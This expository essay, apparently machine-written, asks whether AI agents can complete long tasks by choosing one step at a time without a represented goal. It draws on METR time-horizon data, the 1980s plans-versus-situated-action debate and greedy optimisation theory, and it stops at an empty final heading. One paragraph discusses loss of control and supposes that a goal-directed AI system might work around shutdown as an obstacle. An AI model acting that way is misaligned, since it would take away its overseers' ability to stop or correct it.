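# Can agents finish long tasks by choosing one step at a time, without a represented end goal?

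## What would it mean to finish a long task without a represented end goal?

An AI agent is a program that works on a task by taking an action, observing the result and then taking another. In most current agents, the actions are chosen by a large language model, a neural network trained to continue text. The model receives a record of the work so far and produces the next command, file edit or message. These agents now complete software jobs that take skilled people many hours. Because the model produces one action at a time, it is unclear whether anything in the system has to describe the finished result, or whether a long series of sensible steps is enough.

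Suppose a company asks an agent to replace the library (a package of ready-made code) that its programs use to send web requests. Three hundred files use the old library, and a programmer would need about two days to change them. The agent begins by searching the files for the old library's name, since jobs like this usually begin that way in the text from which the model learned. It opens the first file in the results, swaps the import line, rewrites the calls and runs the tests. One test fails, with a message that the new library raises an error where the old one returned an empty reply. The next action is now fairly obvious, so the agent adds a few lines to catch the error, reruns the tests and opens the next file. Several hundred steps later, the search finds nothing, the tests pass, and the most plausible continuation of the record is a closing note to the user. The agent needed a usable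 cue at each step, but never a picture of the finished code.

### The basic terms

An agent's *policy* is the rule that maps what it has observed to its next action. Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *ReAcTree*, write out the policy of a widely used agent design called ReAct:

aₜ ∼ p(· | P, g, cₜ), where cₜ = (o₁, a₁, o₂, a₂, …, aₜ₋₁, oₜ)

Here cₜ is the context, the record of observations o and actions a up to step t; g is the goal in ordinary language ("move the code base to the new library"); and P is the standing instructions and worked examples. The model assigns probabilities to possible actions given all of these, and the agent draws one. ReAct is a *reactive loop*, meaning that it alternates actions with observations and keeps no separate plan. But it counts a written thought as an action that returns no observation, so an agent can write "payments module first, then the rest" into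 its context. From then on the record contains a plan, even though the design doesn't require one.

A *plan* is a stored sequence or hierarchy of future steps that the agent consults at later steps. In the migration, it might be a file listing the modules in order. Choi and colleagues' agent stores its plan as a tree. The agent splits a request to bring a pudding and a juice to the coffee table into subgoals, such as finding and picking up the pudding, and hands each to a separate node with its own context. Whether an agent has a plan file or tree depends largely on its *scaffold*, the program around the model that supplies prompts, tools, memory and control flow.

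*Horizon* can mean the length of a task, in steps or hours, or how far ahead an agent considers the consequences of its choices. The migration takes several hundred steps, but the agent working on it may consider consequences only one step ahead.

*Lookahead* means working out what candidate actions would lead to and choosing between them on that basis. Before editing a module that most of the three hundred files rely on, an agent with lookahead would trace which files the edit would break and how much repair each would need. Some agents search by trying several branches and returning to an earlier state when one goes badly. As Choi and colleagues point out, such methods usually assume that actions are reversible, and slicing an apple is not. Version control makes most code edits reversible, so this kind of search suits software better than kitchen tasks, though even a software agent can't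 unsend an email to customers.

A *value function* scores a state or an action by the long-run result to be expected from it. If a finished migration counts as 1 and an unfinished one as 0, the value of a state s under a policy π is a probability:

V(s) = Pr(the job gets finished, starting from s and following π)

The value of an action is then the average of V over the states to which the action may lead.

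### Local selection and myopic selection

*Local selection* means choosing only the next action at each step, by any criterion. *Myopic selection* is local selection by a score that ignores consequences beyond the next state. The two are easy to confuse, and much of the argument about step-by-step agents depends on the distinction.

Suppose the migrating agent can next either rewrite the shared module or patch one file at the edge of the code base. Rewriting the module breaks sixty tests at once, but most files then need only small repairs, which raises the chance of finishing the job to, say, 90%. Patching the file breaks nothing and leaves that chance at 60%. An agent that scores edits by the number of tests failing right afterwards will patch the file, while one that uses an accurate value function will rewrite the module. Both agents choose a single action, store no plan and simulate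 nothing, so an observer who knew only that they work one step at a time could not tell which was short-sighted.

The value function usually comes from training, in which many completed attempts shape its scores. Foresight computed during training and stored in a policy is called *amortised planning*, because the computation is done once and its benefit is spread over later uses.

### Four properties that often run together

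People who disagree over whether an agent "has a goal" may have any of four properties in mind: a goal represented somewhere, a plan represented somewhere, lookahead when choosing a step, or training on final outcomes. Each can occur without the other three.

A thermostat has a represented goal, because its set temperature describes a desired state and its switching depends on that setting. But it stores no steps, makes no predictions and has had no training.

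A script of forty commands for installing a program is a plan, but the computer that runs it holds no description of the state the commands are meant to produce. The script's author had such a description but did not include it in the script.

An example of lookahead alone would be a small robot that wanders around a room. For every possible turn, it predicts where it would be two seconds later, and it discards the turns that end in a wall. The robot has a criterion of avoiding collisions but no destination, and no state of the room would count as finished.

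Training on outcomes can also be enough by itself. For example, a learning program can fill in a table with one arrow for each square of a maze, by trial and error, with a reward only at the exit. A device then moves through the maze by looking up the arrow for its current square. The table doesn't describe the exit or list a route, and the device doesn't compare possible futures, yet it gets out from any square that the training covered. This shows that an agent can finish a task without a represented end goal, but we can conclude little from it about the migration, where almost no state of the files appeared in training and a policy therefore has to generalise.

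Language-model agents combine these properties. The user's request puts a goal in the prompt, and developers also train the models by reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behaviour led to a good result. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) attributes gains in coding and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer, to this training. An agent that performs the migration today therefore probably has a represented goal and a history of training on outcomes. It may or may not write a plan. It is harder to tell whether the agent looks ahead, because any lookahead could happen inside the network without appearing in the text.

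### Where a goal may sit

An agent has a represented end goal if its choices depend on a description of the finished state. For example, suppose an agent is asked to move code to a new library. If someone changes the library's name in the request and the agent's edits stay the same, the request was not working as a goal. Such a description can be in several places, and "without a represented end goal" has a weaker or stronger meaning depending on how many of those places it rules out.

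| Place | Example in the migration | Weak reading | Strong reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | The user's request | Allowed | Excluded |
| Files and tests | A specification or test suite that the company supplied | Allowed | Excluded |
| Weights | A learned internal state that stands for the finished code | Excluded | Excluded |
| Separate planner | A module that holds the target and hands out subtasks | Excluded | Excluded |

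On the weak reading, the agent may use any description of the result that people give it, but it forms none of its own. A progress file in which the agent describes the finished state would therefore violate this condition, even though it is only a file. On the strong reading, no description of the result exists anywhere in the system.

Almost no agent in ordinary use meets the strong condition, because the goal g is an input to its policy. The maze table meets it. An agent whose prompt states only a routine, such as "fix the next failing test", might also meet it, provided that the tests don't effectively specify the result. For language-model agents, the dispute is over the weak reading, namely whether a system given a one-line request has to form a fuller representation of the result or can finish using only the request and the cues it encounters along the way.

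Whether agents need a represented end goal matters for loss of control, the danger that people can no longer correct or stop an AI system. A system that represents a goal and searches for ways to reach it may work around a shutdown as it would any other obstacle. If agents can finish long tasks by following local cues, their competence alone is weaker evidence of that danger. However, Nate Soares argues in *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things* that reliable success at such tasks already amounts to wanting in a behaviourist sense.

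### How long a task can agents complete?

The most cited measurements come from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. Its *50% time horizon* is the length of task at which an agent is expected to succeed half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* measures that length by how long a human expert needs, so a twelve-hour horizon refers to the expert's working time, not the agent's running time.

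METR set out the method in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). Its researchers timed people with relevant expertise on a collection of tasks and then gave the same tasks to the models. Each model made about eight attempts per task, most of them in METR's own scaffold, as Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* explains. For each model METR then fits a logistic curve to success against the logarithm of human time, which comes to

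Pr(success on a task of length t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where h is the horizon and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. At t = h the probability is one half. Half is a low standard for most work, and stricter standards shorten the horizon a good deal. If β were 1, an agent with a twelve-hour horizon would reach 80% success only on tasks of three hours or less.

The values have risen quickly. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, lists about 30 seconds for GPT-3.5 (the model behind the original ChatGPT), 4 minutes for GPT-4 (March 2023), 40 minutes for o1 (December 2024), 3 hours for GPT-5 (August 2025) and 12 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026). METR (2026) put the doubling time over the full series since 2019 at 196 days.

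The twelve-hour figure is much less certain than the earlier ones. Cotra, who works at METR, gives it a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026). The task collection contains few very long tasks, and for many of those METR had to estimate the human time rather than measure it. Opus 4.6 also solved some of the hardest tasks, so the collection gives little evidence of its upper limit. *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it* reported that Anthropic's next leading model, Claude Mythos Preview, reached roughly 16 hours, the edge of the measurable range, where METR itself warns of noise. Sixteen hours is two working days, so the migration is about as long as the tasks at which this collection stops being informative.

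Two reanalyses help show which parts of the record are solid. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, carried the uncertainty in the human times through the whole calculation. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variant, but a systematic error as large as the spread between individual people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found, across 228 tasks and 26 AI systems, that tasks that take humans 30 minutes are hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take them 2 minutes. Extending the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold gains.

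*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) extends METR's earlier tests with far longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Newsroom America reports that some capabilities are still improving exponentially, but when models had to design new AI evaluations, METR's staff judged none of the designs useful.

In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), METR observed that agents often struggled more with stringing actions together than with single steps. It attributed the growth in time horizons mainly to greater reliability and a better ability to adapt to mistakes. An agent that fixes each failed test as it appears would improve in this way, but so would an agent that was learning to look ahead, so the horizon figures can't be used to tell which is happening.

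The tasks may also make step-by-step work look more effective than it would be in real jobs. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin cites METR's own list of how the tasks differ from those jobs: a computer scores every task, no other agents interfere, resources are rarely tight, and a single mistake has serious consequences in very few tasks. In those conditions an agent can usually recover from a poor step, because it will see the result and can try again.

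Figures from everyday work are lower. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, November 2026) argues from data released by OpenAI and Google that agents inside those companies manage much shorter tasks than extrapolations from METR's chart imply. OpenAI's coding agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person 2 to 4 hours, up from 23% in March, and 35% of those that would take 4 to 8 hours, up from 13%, according to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a Russian trade-press report. These figures suggest that agents succeed half the time on tasks of a few hours at most, much shorter than the two-day migration. OpenAI cautions that its staff may have changed the mix of tasks they gave the agents as the models improved. Success also varied greatly with the kind of work. The agents succeeded in 79% of cases when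 they monitored training runs and in 25% when they wrote code for the systems that serve models to users.

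## How did earlier AI and cognitive science argue over plans and improvisation?

Between about 1985 and 1993, researchers in artificial intelligence and cognitive science argued over whether organised activity needs a plan. They studied tasks that were small by present standards, such as pushing boxes between rooms or surviving in an arcade game. But they wrote most of their programs by hand, so anyone could check where each action came from, which is rarely possible with a language model.

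### The classical view

In *Plans and the Structure of Behavior* (1960), the psychologists George Miller, Eugene Galanter and Karl Pribram explained behaviour by plans, which they defined as hierarchical processes that control the order of a sequence of operations, much as a program does in a computer. The smallest unit of a plan was a feedback loop. For example, someone hammering a nail checks whether the head is flush with the wood, strikes if it isn't, and checks again. According to Agre and Chapman's *What are plans for?* (1988), AI took the word "execution" mainly from the 1960 book, along with the idea that carrying out a plan is the easy part.

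Richard Fikes and Nils Nilsson of the Stanford Research Institute (SRI) turned the idea into a program in 1971. Their planner, STRIPS, worked out action sequences for Shakey, a wheeled robot that moved boxes around a set of rooms. STRIPS described the world as a list of facts and each possible action as an *operator*. The operator for pushing a box from place x to place y looks like this, slightly simplified:

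| Part | Content of push(box, x, y) |
|---|---|
| Preconditions | At(box, x), At(robot, x) |
| Delete list | At(box, x), At(robot, x) |
| Add list | At(box, y), At(robot, y) |

The planner may apply an operator only when its preconditions hold. It then computes the new state by removing the facts on the operator's delete list and adding those on its add list.

Suppose the robot is at a, the box is at b, and the goal is At(box, c). STRIPS compares the goal with the present facts and chooses the last step first, push(box, b, c), because it would supply the missing fact. That operator requires the robot to be at b, so getting there becomes a subgoal, and the finished plan is go(a, b) followed by push(box, b, c). This classical design combined a represented end goal, lookahead, and a plan, three properties that can occur separately.

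Shakey checked its progress as it carried out a plan. After each action, a companion program compared the facts with a table of conditions and resumed at the latest step from which the rest of the plan would still work. Shakey could repeat a failed push or skip one that had become unnecessary.

Agre and Chapman, who worked at MIT, thought that this kind of repair didn't go far enough. Someone going to the kitchen for a pen will take one from a desk outside the door if they see it there. A program that only checks whether its plan still works would miss that pen, and no planner can list every such opportunity in advance. They also argued that a symbol like "box" in an operator leaves out the work of identifying the actual box. Finding the object a plan refers to may be the hardest part of the job, as when someone looks for their car in a car park or their suitcase on an airport carousel.

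### Suchman's photocopier

The anthropologist Lucy Suchman worked at Xerox, where designers had built a photocopier on the assumption that people's actions reflect plans. Its computerised help system was meant to act as an expert in using the copier. For her thesis, *Plans and Situated Actions* (Suchman, 1985), she recorded people using the machine. Her transcripts had separate columns for the few events the copier could register, such as a pressed button, and for everything else users said and did. Two people puzzling aloud over an instruction showed plenty of signs of confusion, but hardly any of them reached the help system. Suchman concluded that the machine's insensitivity to particular circumstances was both a resource for its designers and a fundamental limitation.

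She concluded more generally that plans do not determine what people do. A plan stated beforehand has to be vague because nobody can foresee the circumstances, and a plan reconstructed afterwards leaves out the improvising. Plans are one of the resources people use to work out what to do.

Agre and Chapman gave an everyday example of a plan used in this way. They sent three people who didn't know the area from Agre's flat in Boston to a subway station about three blocks away, with one sentence of directions. The sentence left out a detour around a fence and didn't warn that one of the named streets had no sign. All three arrived, because they could interpret each phrase once they saw what was in front of them. A language-model agent that reads its own note "payments module first" uses a plan in much the same way, since it still has to work out which files count and what to do with them.

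Suchman begins her thesis by comparing two navigators, an example she took from the anthropologist Gerald Berreman. A European navigator charts a course and relates every move to it. When something unexpected happens, he first alters the course and then responds. A navigator from Truk, in Micronesia, steers by wind, waves, stars and the sound of water on the hull. He can't describe his course, but he can point to his destination at any moment. The comparison is evidence that people can do without plans, but it doesn't show that they can do without a represented end goal, because the Trukese navigator has one.

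In the 1987 book that grew out of the thesis, Suchman described a canoeist who plans a route down some rapids but abandons it in the current and relies on skill. Vera and Simon (1993), in *Situated Action*, objected that this contradicts the experience of canoeists. (Herbert Simon was one of the founders of AI.) They argued that an expert's plan is a rough path and ways of getting back to it. The canoeist first avoids the rock and then returns to the path. They added that planning matters most in tasks where errors are hard to undo. This seems right, because even a canoeist who improvises every stroke has to decide to keep left of a waterfall before reaching it.

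### Pengi and Brooks's robots

Agre and Chapman also built a working program, Pengi, which played the arcade game Pengo. In the game, the player steers a penguin through a maze of ice blocks while bees chase it. The penguin can kick a block, which slides in a straight line and kills any bee it hits. Pengi had a visual system, a simple motor system and, between the two, a fixed network of logic gates that computed the next move.

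A conventional program would have named each bee, say BEE-34, and tracked its position. Pengi instead used labels such as "the-bee-I-am-chasing", which applied to whichever bee filled that role, so one rule covered every bee. Spector's *Situated Activity* gives two rules in this style: when you are being chased, run away; if you run into a wall, kick through it. Together they produce a cycle of fleeing and kicking, although neither rule specifies repetition.

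Agre and Chapman work through a harder case, in which no block is in line with the bee. If the penguin kicks one block to the right, that block will stop against a second one, in line with the bee. A planner would store four steps: go to the left of the block, kick it, go above it, kick it again. Pengi stored no such steps. Its visual system detected the arrangement of two blocks and a bee, and the network responded by sending the penguin to the first block. After the first kick, the visual system detected a block in line with a bee, and Pengi went above the block and kicked it again because of that alignment, not because it had reached step four of a plan.

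Pengi therefore chose one action at a time without being short-sighted. Walking to a block that can't yet hit anything is worthwhile only because of what it makes possible later. The foresight came from Agre and Chapman, who had worked out common patterns of play in advance and designed the network around them. This resembles amortised planning, with programmers doing the work that training does today. It also explains why, as they admitted, Pengi regularly did silly things in situations they hadn't yet wired it to handle.

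Rodney Brooks, also at MIT, built robots from layers of control, each linking sensors to motors independently. Vera and Simon describe one that had no central map. Its lowest layer read the sonars every second, halted the robot if something lay straight ahead and turned it away from nearby objects. A second layer made the robot wander, and a third made it explore. The higher layers overrode or competed with signals in the lower ones, so the robot kept avoiding obstacles while it headed for something distant.

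Another robot from Brooks's laboratory, Herbert, collected drink cans from offices. In *Elephants Don't Play Chess* (1990), Brooks explained how its parts worked together without exchanging messages about what they had done. One group of behaviours drove the robot until a can was in front of the arm. Another group monitored the wheels and started the arm when they stopped turning. The hand closed when something broke a light beam between its fingers. Each stage left the world in a condition that triggered the next, so the robot needed no list of stages. Brooks concluded that the world can serve as its own best model. A later theorem about world models challenges this view.

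It was unclear how widely such designs would work. Vera and Simon report that Chuck Thorpe's group had built indoor robots similar to Brooks's, and that these failed badly outdoors.

### A reaction for every situation

Marcel Schoppers proposed keeping the planner but running it in advance. In *Universal Plans for Reactive Robots in Unpredictable Environments* (Schoppers, 1987), a planner prepares reactions for all the situations that might arise, and the robot uses whichever part fits what has actually happened, even if someone sabotages its work. A *universal plan* is a complete policy, like the table of arrows for a maze, but it comes from a planner rather than from trial and error.

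Matthew Ginsberg replied that such tables would be impossibly large. Ginsberg, in *Universal Planning*, considers an agent with n sensors, each of which reads 0 or 1, and a possible primitive actions. The sensors can distinguish 2^n situations. Since a universal plan may assign any combination of actions to each situation, the number of different universal plans is

(2^a)^(2^n)

He then counts the circuits that could store them. A circuit of g gates has 16 possible types for each gate, and each of its 2g + a inputs can come from any of g + n signals. There are therefore at most

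16^g × (g + n)^(2g + a)

circuits of that size. For every universal plan to have a circuit, the second number must be at least as large as the first, which forces g to grow exponentially with n. With thirty sensors and a single yes-or-no decision, almost all universal plans need more than 20 million gates. With sixty sensors, they need more than 10^16.

Ginsberg's example of a hard case was stacking nine lettered blocks to spell "fruitcake", which involves more than 9! (362,880) situations. He also considered a baby who keeps moving the blocks. A person might respond by carrying two blocks at once or locking the baby in the bathroom, and the best choice depends on details such as whose baby it is. He accepted that an agent can prepare for all the reasonably likely contingencies, but argued that it must be able to think when something else happens.

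Chapman (1989), in *Penguins Can Make Cake*, answered that the counting argument applies to arbitrary functions, and useful behaviour isn't arbitrary. By the same argument, vision would be impossible, because the number of possible images grows exponentially with the number of pixels. A system can also keep a little memory, whereas a universal plan responds only to the present sensor readings.

Chapman wrote Blockhead, a program whose central circuit had only 152 gates. It copied a stack of lettered blocks in a scene with 45 blocks, which allows about 10^56 arrangements. Blockhead used a few visual markers to do this. It placed one on the bottom block of the model stack, found a loose block with the same letter, cleared away any blocks on top of it, and moved it into position. It then moved the first marker up one block and repeated the procedure until the marker reached empty space. The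 circuit could be small because it used very little information about the scene. To clear a block, for example, it didn't need to know the letters on the blocks above.

Blockhead shows that the number of situations a policy covers is a poor guide to its size. It is weaker evidence that an agent can work without a represented end goal, because Blockhead can see the model stack it is copying, which shows the finished result. The task was also forgiving, since moving a block onto the table never made the copy impossible. Chapman himself called both the system and the problem trivial.

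Stored reactions take up space but save time, and Schoppers (1989), in *In Defense of Reaction Plans as Caches*, favoured using more space without going to the extreme that Ginsberg attacked. In his closing reply, *Ginsberg Replies to Chapman and Schoppers*, Ginsberg (1989) distinguished plans that specify an action for every situation from stores that cover only some situations and mostly hold the results of earlier planning. He thought that he, Chapman and Schoppers all accepted this distinction.

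The exchange did not establish which problems have enough structure for a small policy. Jonsson and Backstrom later proved in *On the Size of Reactive Plans* that some planning problems with very simple operators have no universal plan that is small, fast and always successful when a solution exists, unless a widely held conjecture in complexity theory is false. So although structure can make a small policy work for Blockhead, it may not do so for every agent.

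In *Today the earwig, tomorrow man?* (1991), a reply to Brooks, David Kirsh agreed that a surprising amount of intelligent activity needs no reasoning, provided that a creature's perception picks out the right features of its surroundings. But he thought that acting without reasoning would fail where the present scene doesn't determine what to do. His examples included taking precautions against a future danger, predicting what another agent will do and following a new recipe. He argued that such tasks require concepts, and that concepts also make learning and control much easier.

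Jill Larkin's work on coffee-making, which Vera and Simon describe, supports Kirsh's worry because it shows that people who rely on visible cues make mistakes when they can't see a relevant fact. Of 100 errors she observed, 70 occurred because the equipment hid something important, such as whether the pot was already full.

### Were these systems symbolic after all?

Vera and Simon accepted that programs like Pengi worked, but denied that they were a new kind of system. They defined a symbol as a pattern that stands for something and that a system can compare with other patterns and use to guide its behaviour. By this definition, "the-bee-I-am-chasing" is a symbol, even though it refers to different bees at different times, just as the word "she" refers to different people. Brooks's robots also use symbols by this definition, because they convert sonar readings into signals that control the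 motors.

They supported this with the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a pile of disks one at a time from one peg to another and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. A program can solve it by splitting the task into subtasks and keeping a stack of unfinished goals in memory. Such a program needn't look at the puzzle, but it fails if someone moves a disk.

Their other method needs no stack. The program finds the largest disk that isn't yet on the target peg. If it can't move that disk, its new goal is to move the largest disk in the way to the remaining peg, and it repeats this step until it reaches a disk it can move. After each move, it checks the disks' positions and starts afresh, so it can resume after any interruption. With three disks on peg A and C as the target, the middle disk blocks the largest and should go to B, but the smallest blocks the middle one,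 so the program first moves the smallest to C.

With this method, the program completes the three-disk puzzle's seven moves without storing the sequence, working out each move from the current position. But it represents the target peg and works back from it to a possible move every time. The method therefore supports Agre and Chapman's view of plans, but not the view that agents can do without goals. Vera and Simon also note that beginners often use versions of this method and tend to move towards the planned one as they improve.

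*Cognitive Science* printed several replies, including a five-page one by Suchman, *Response to Vera and Simon's situated action*. In her thesis, Suchman had already looked for the processes that make behaviour meaningful in the relations between people and their situations, as social scientists do, rather than inside a person's head, as psychologists do. On that view, showing that a program contains symbols doesn't explain how two people at a copier come to understand each other.

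Clancey (1993), in *Situated Action*, accused Vera and Simon of a category error. He argued that people create and interpret symbols such as maps and written plans, and scientists can describe a brain or a strand of DNA in symbols, but this doesn't show that the brain works by manipulating symbols of the same kind. He agreed that symbolic models describe behaviour usefully, and he did not reject plans or representations. He objected that Vera and Simon's term "symbol system" covers vending machines, cats and people, so it gives a robot designer little guidance.

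Clancey's last point is the most useful for judging agents. If every system that responds to patterns counts as symbolic, we can't use the label to determine whether a system stores a plan, represents a goal or looks ahead.

### Hybrids, and what the dispute left open

Many engineers responded by combining the two approaches. Vera and Simon describe Navlab, a driverless vehicle with a neural network that learned to steer by matching camera images to a human driver's movements. The network followed roads well but couldn't decide to turn left to reach a destination, so a separate module with a map took over for that. Chapman opposed such combinations in 1989, arguing that planning required too much computation and reactive systems looked too little ahead for either to make up for the other's weakness.

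The Procedural Reasoning System, developed at SRI, combined planning and improvisation more closely. Georgeff, Lansky and Schoppers (1987), in *Reasoning and Planning In Dynamic Domains*, used it to control a mobile robot. The program kept explicit records of what its designers called beliefs, desires and intentions, along with a library of procedures for reaching goals or reacting to events. It could start a procedure while leaving much of the plan undecided until it was needed, and it could switch to another procedure if the situation changed.

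In *Plans and Resource-Bounded Practical Reasoning* (1988), Michael Bratman, David Israel and Martha Pollack argued that a limited agent would want plans of this sort because they save thought by ruling options out. For example, an agent committed to migrating the payments module first can dismiss a tempting clean-up elsewhere without weighing its merits, because the clean-up conflicts with the plan. A second mechanism lets a few important events prompt the agent to reconsider, such as news that the company is about to delete the module. On this account, the plan still affects what the agent does even though, as Suchman had insisted, it doesn't dictate each action.

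By then the two sides agreed on much. *An Architecture For Intelligent Reactive Systems* (Kaelbling, 1987) allowed that, for simple tasks in carefully engineered settings, a robot could follow a plan without checking the results, but nobody defended doing so elsewhere. Pengi and the Tower of Hanoi program had shown that a system can carry out an organised series of steps without storing the series. Agre and Chapman accepted that many activities require plans.

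Part of the remaining disagreement was about the meaning of "plan". Vera and Simon counted as a plan any strategy that determines each next action from current information. By that definition, Suchman's canoeist and Pengi always have a plan, but such a strategy is now usually called a policy. Agre and Chapman wanted to reserve "planning" for cases with an actual plan, and regarded "reactive planning" as a contradiction in terms.

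The remaining substantive question was how much foresight an agent can acquire before it acts. Programmers had supplied that foresight in Pengi and Blockhead, and a planner supplied it in Schoppers's scheme. Chapman thought that learning from practice might remove Pengi's main limitations, including its inability to recognize some new situations, but in 1989 he reported only that he and Agre were still working on such learning.

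## When is choosing only the next step enough?

In theory, an agent can learn the long-run value of its actions before it starts a task, then choose only the next step at each point. The mathematician Richard Bellman showed this in the 1950s for problems in which the present state contains everything that affects what happens next. The optimal action value, Q*(s, a), is the long-run result an agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and chooses as well as possible from then on. An agent that always takes the action with the best Q* acts optimally without looking ahead.

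### Acting on perfect scores

If each action has a cost and leads to a definite next state s′, Q* is the total cost of finishing, and lower is better:

Q*(s, a) = cost of a + the lowest Q* of any action available in s′

Suppose a job can get from Start to Done by several routes, with each step taking some hours.

| Step | Hours for this step | Q* (hours to finish) |
|---|---|---|
| Start → A | 1 | 8 |
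| Start → B | 3 | 6 |
| A → C | 2 | 10 |
| A → D | 6 | 7 |
| B → C | 1 | 9 |
| B → D | 2 | 3 |
| C → Done | 8 | 8 |
| D → Done | 1 | 1 |

We fill in the last column by working backwards from Done. The step from D takes 1 hour and finishes the job, so its Q* is 1. The step from B to D takes 2 hours and leaves 1 hour of work, so its Q* is 2 + 1 = 3. The step from Start to B takes 3 hours and leaves 3 hours of work, so its Q* is 3 + 3 = 6.

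An agent that always takes the quickest next step goes through A and C and needs 11 hours, while one that takes the step with the lowest Q* goes through B and D and needs 6.

The agent using Q* doesn't even have to know where a step leads. Its table, like the maze table, doesn't describe the finished state. But we needed that description, along with every step and its cost, to calculate the table. If the goal moved, many of the numbers would be wrong, and the agent couldn't correct them from the table alone.

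The hard part is therefore obtaining the optimal values, Q*. According to *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a textbook chapter on reinforcement learning, solving for them directly is like an exhaustive search. Backgammon has about 10^20 states, so the calculation would take thousands of years even on a very fast computer. In practice, learning programs have to approximate these values.

Approximate values can be enough, because the agent only needs to give the best action the highest estimate. At Start the two values differ by 2, so the agent still chooses B if each estimate is wrong by less than 1. Neural networks play strong chess in much the same way, without searching through possible sequences of later moves.

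### A rule for the Tower of Hanoi

A simple rule can sometimes replace the scores. Unlike Vera and Simon's method for the Tower of Hanoi, the following rule solves the puzzle without mentioning a target peg:

- On odd-numbered turns, move the smallest disk one peg along the cycle A → B → C → A.
- On even-numbered turns, make the only legal move of another disk. If there is none, stop.

With two disks on peg A, the rule runs as follows:

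| Turn | Move | Peg A | Peg B | Peg C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | large, small | | |
| 1 | small disk to B | large | small | |
| 2 | large disk to C | | small | large |
| 3 | small disk to C | | | large, small |
| 4 | no legal move, so stop | | | large, small |

The agent can stop without recognising the finished tower. On even-numbered turns, it can only move a disk between the two pegs that the smallest disk isn't on. If either of those pegs holds a disk, exactly one such move is legal. If both are empty, all the disks are on one peg and the agent stops.

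The direction of the cycle encodes the goal. If the smallest disk goes A → C → B → A instead, the two disks finish on B. The right direction also depends on the number of disks, since three disks would finish on B with the original cycle. Whoever chooses the direction has to know the target peg and whether the number of disks is odd or even, but the agent can follow the rule without knowing either.

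A fixed rule for choosing each move solves the Tower of Hanoi with n disks in 2ⁿ − 1 moves, the fewest possible. Twenty disks take 1,048,575 moves, and language models have completed a run of that length. A task can therefore be very long without requiring the agent to look ahead at any step.

But the rule can fail when someone interferes. If someone shifts the small disk from B to C after turn 1, the large disk can only go to B, the small one moves on to A, and the two keep circling the pegs without ever stacking. Vera and Simon's method, which uses the target, would recover. Solving the undisturbed puzzle doesn't require a represented end goal, but having one makes the solution more robust.

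### When greedy choice is safe

Bellman's agent and the Hanoi rule choose one step at a time, but they rely on foresight that someone has supplied. On some problems, choosing each step without looking ahead also works. Computer scientists call a method *greedy* if it takes the option that looks best at each step and never reconsiders.

Suppose a company wants to connect four offices as cheaply as possible. The available cables are W–X for £1,000, X–Y for £2,000, W–Y for £3,000, Y–Z for £4,000 and X–Z for £5,000. The greedy method keeps buying the cheapest cable that doesn't close a loop. It buys W–X and X–Y, skips W–Y because those offices are already connected, and buys Y–Z. The total is £7,000, and no other network is cheaper.

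Greedy choice works here because the loop-free sets of cables form a *matroid*. A matroid is a collection of permitted sets, including the empty set, with two properties:

- Every part of a permitted set is also permitted.
- If one permitted set is larger than another, the larger contains an item that you can add to the smaller and still have a permitted set.

Jack Edmonds proved that greedy choice gives the best possible total on every weighted matroid. Early choices are safe because items can be exchanged between sets, so no purchase can leave the company with a network it can't complete.

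Greedy choice has a weaker guarantee for problems with diminishing returns. A measure of success is *submodular* if an item never adds more to a collection than it would add to any part of that collection. Suppose the migrating agent has time for two of three tests and wants to check as many of six modules as possible. Test X covers modules 1, 2, 3 and 4, test Y covers 1, 2 and 5, and test Z covers 3, 4 and 6. Greedy choice picks X first, and either remaining test then adds one module, for a total of five. Y and Z together would have covered all six.

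In 1978, George Nemhauser, Laurence Wolsey and Marshall Fisher proved a limit on this kind of loss. If adding an item never lowers the total, a greedy choice of k items achieves at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best possible total. At each step, adding all k items of the best set would close the gap between the current total and the best one. Because of diminishing returns, at least one of those items would close at least 1/k of the gap on its own, so the greedy choice does too. After k steps, the remaining gap is at most (1 − 1/k)ᵏ of the best total, which is always less than 1/e.

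Many projects don't have diminishing returns, because one step makes another more valuable. In the migration, for instance, rewriting the shared module brings no benefit until the agent has made the small repairs that follow.

### The same task with a different score

Even when steps depend on each other, a one-step score may work if it measures the right thing. *Depth or Description?* (Sengupta, 2026) studies agents that choose which questions to ask before making a decision.

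In one simple case, an agent has to say whether two hidden bits differ, and each bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1. It can ask two questions, each revealing one bit. Learning one bit leaves the answer at fifty-fifty, so if the agent scores each question by how much it would learn about the answer, both score zero at first. If it scores them by how much it would learn about the bits themselves, both score above zero, so it asks both and gets the answer right.

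Suppose the agent can also ask about an irrelevant fact with four equally likely values. If the agent's description of the hidden situation includes this fact, the irrelevant question provides two bits of information while each useful question provides one, so the agent asks the irrelevant question first and then has too few questions left. Exact two-step lookahead would choose correctly whether or not the description included this fact.

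Sengupta also used a larger task in which one question reveals where to look for the answer but nothing about the answer. With a score based on the hidden cause, the agent asked that question first in all five fitted models. It reached 95.9% accuracy, compared with 88.5% for a three-step lookahead that took about 6,600 times as much work. However, Sengupta did not plan the accuracy comparison in advance, and the score failed on another task, where the description of the hidden cause included every feature. The guarantee for greedy choice under diminishing returns, as Sengupta points out, depends on the agent's objective as well as the task, so someone still has to find a suitable objective.

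### Correcting the score along the way

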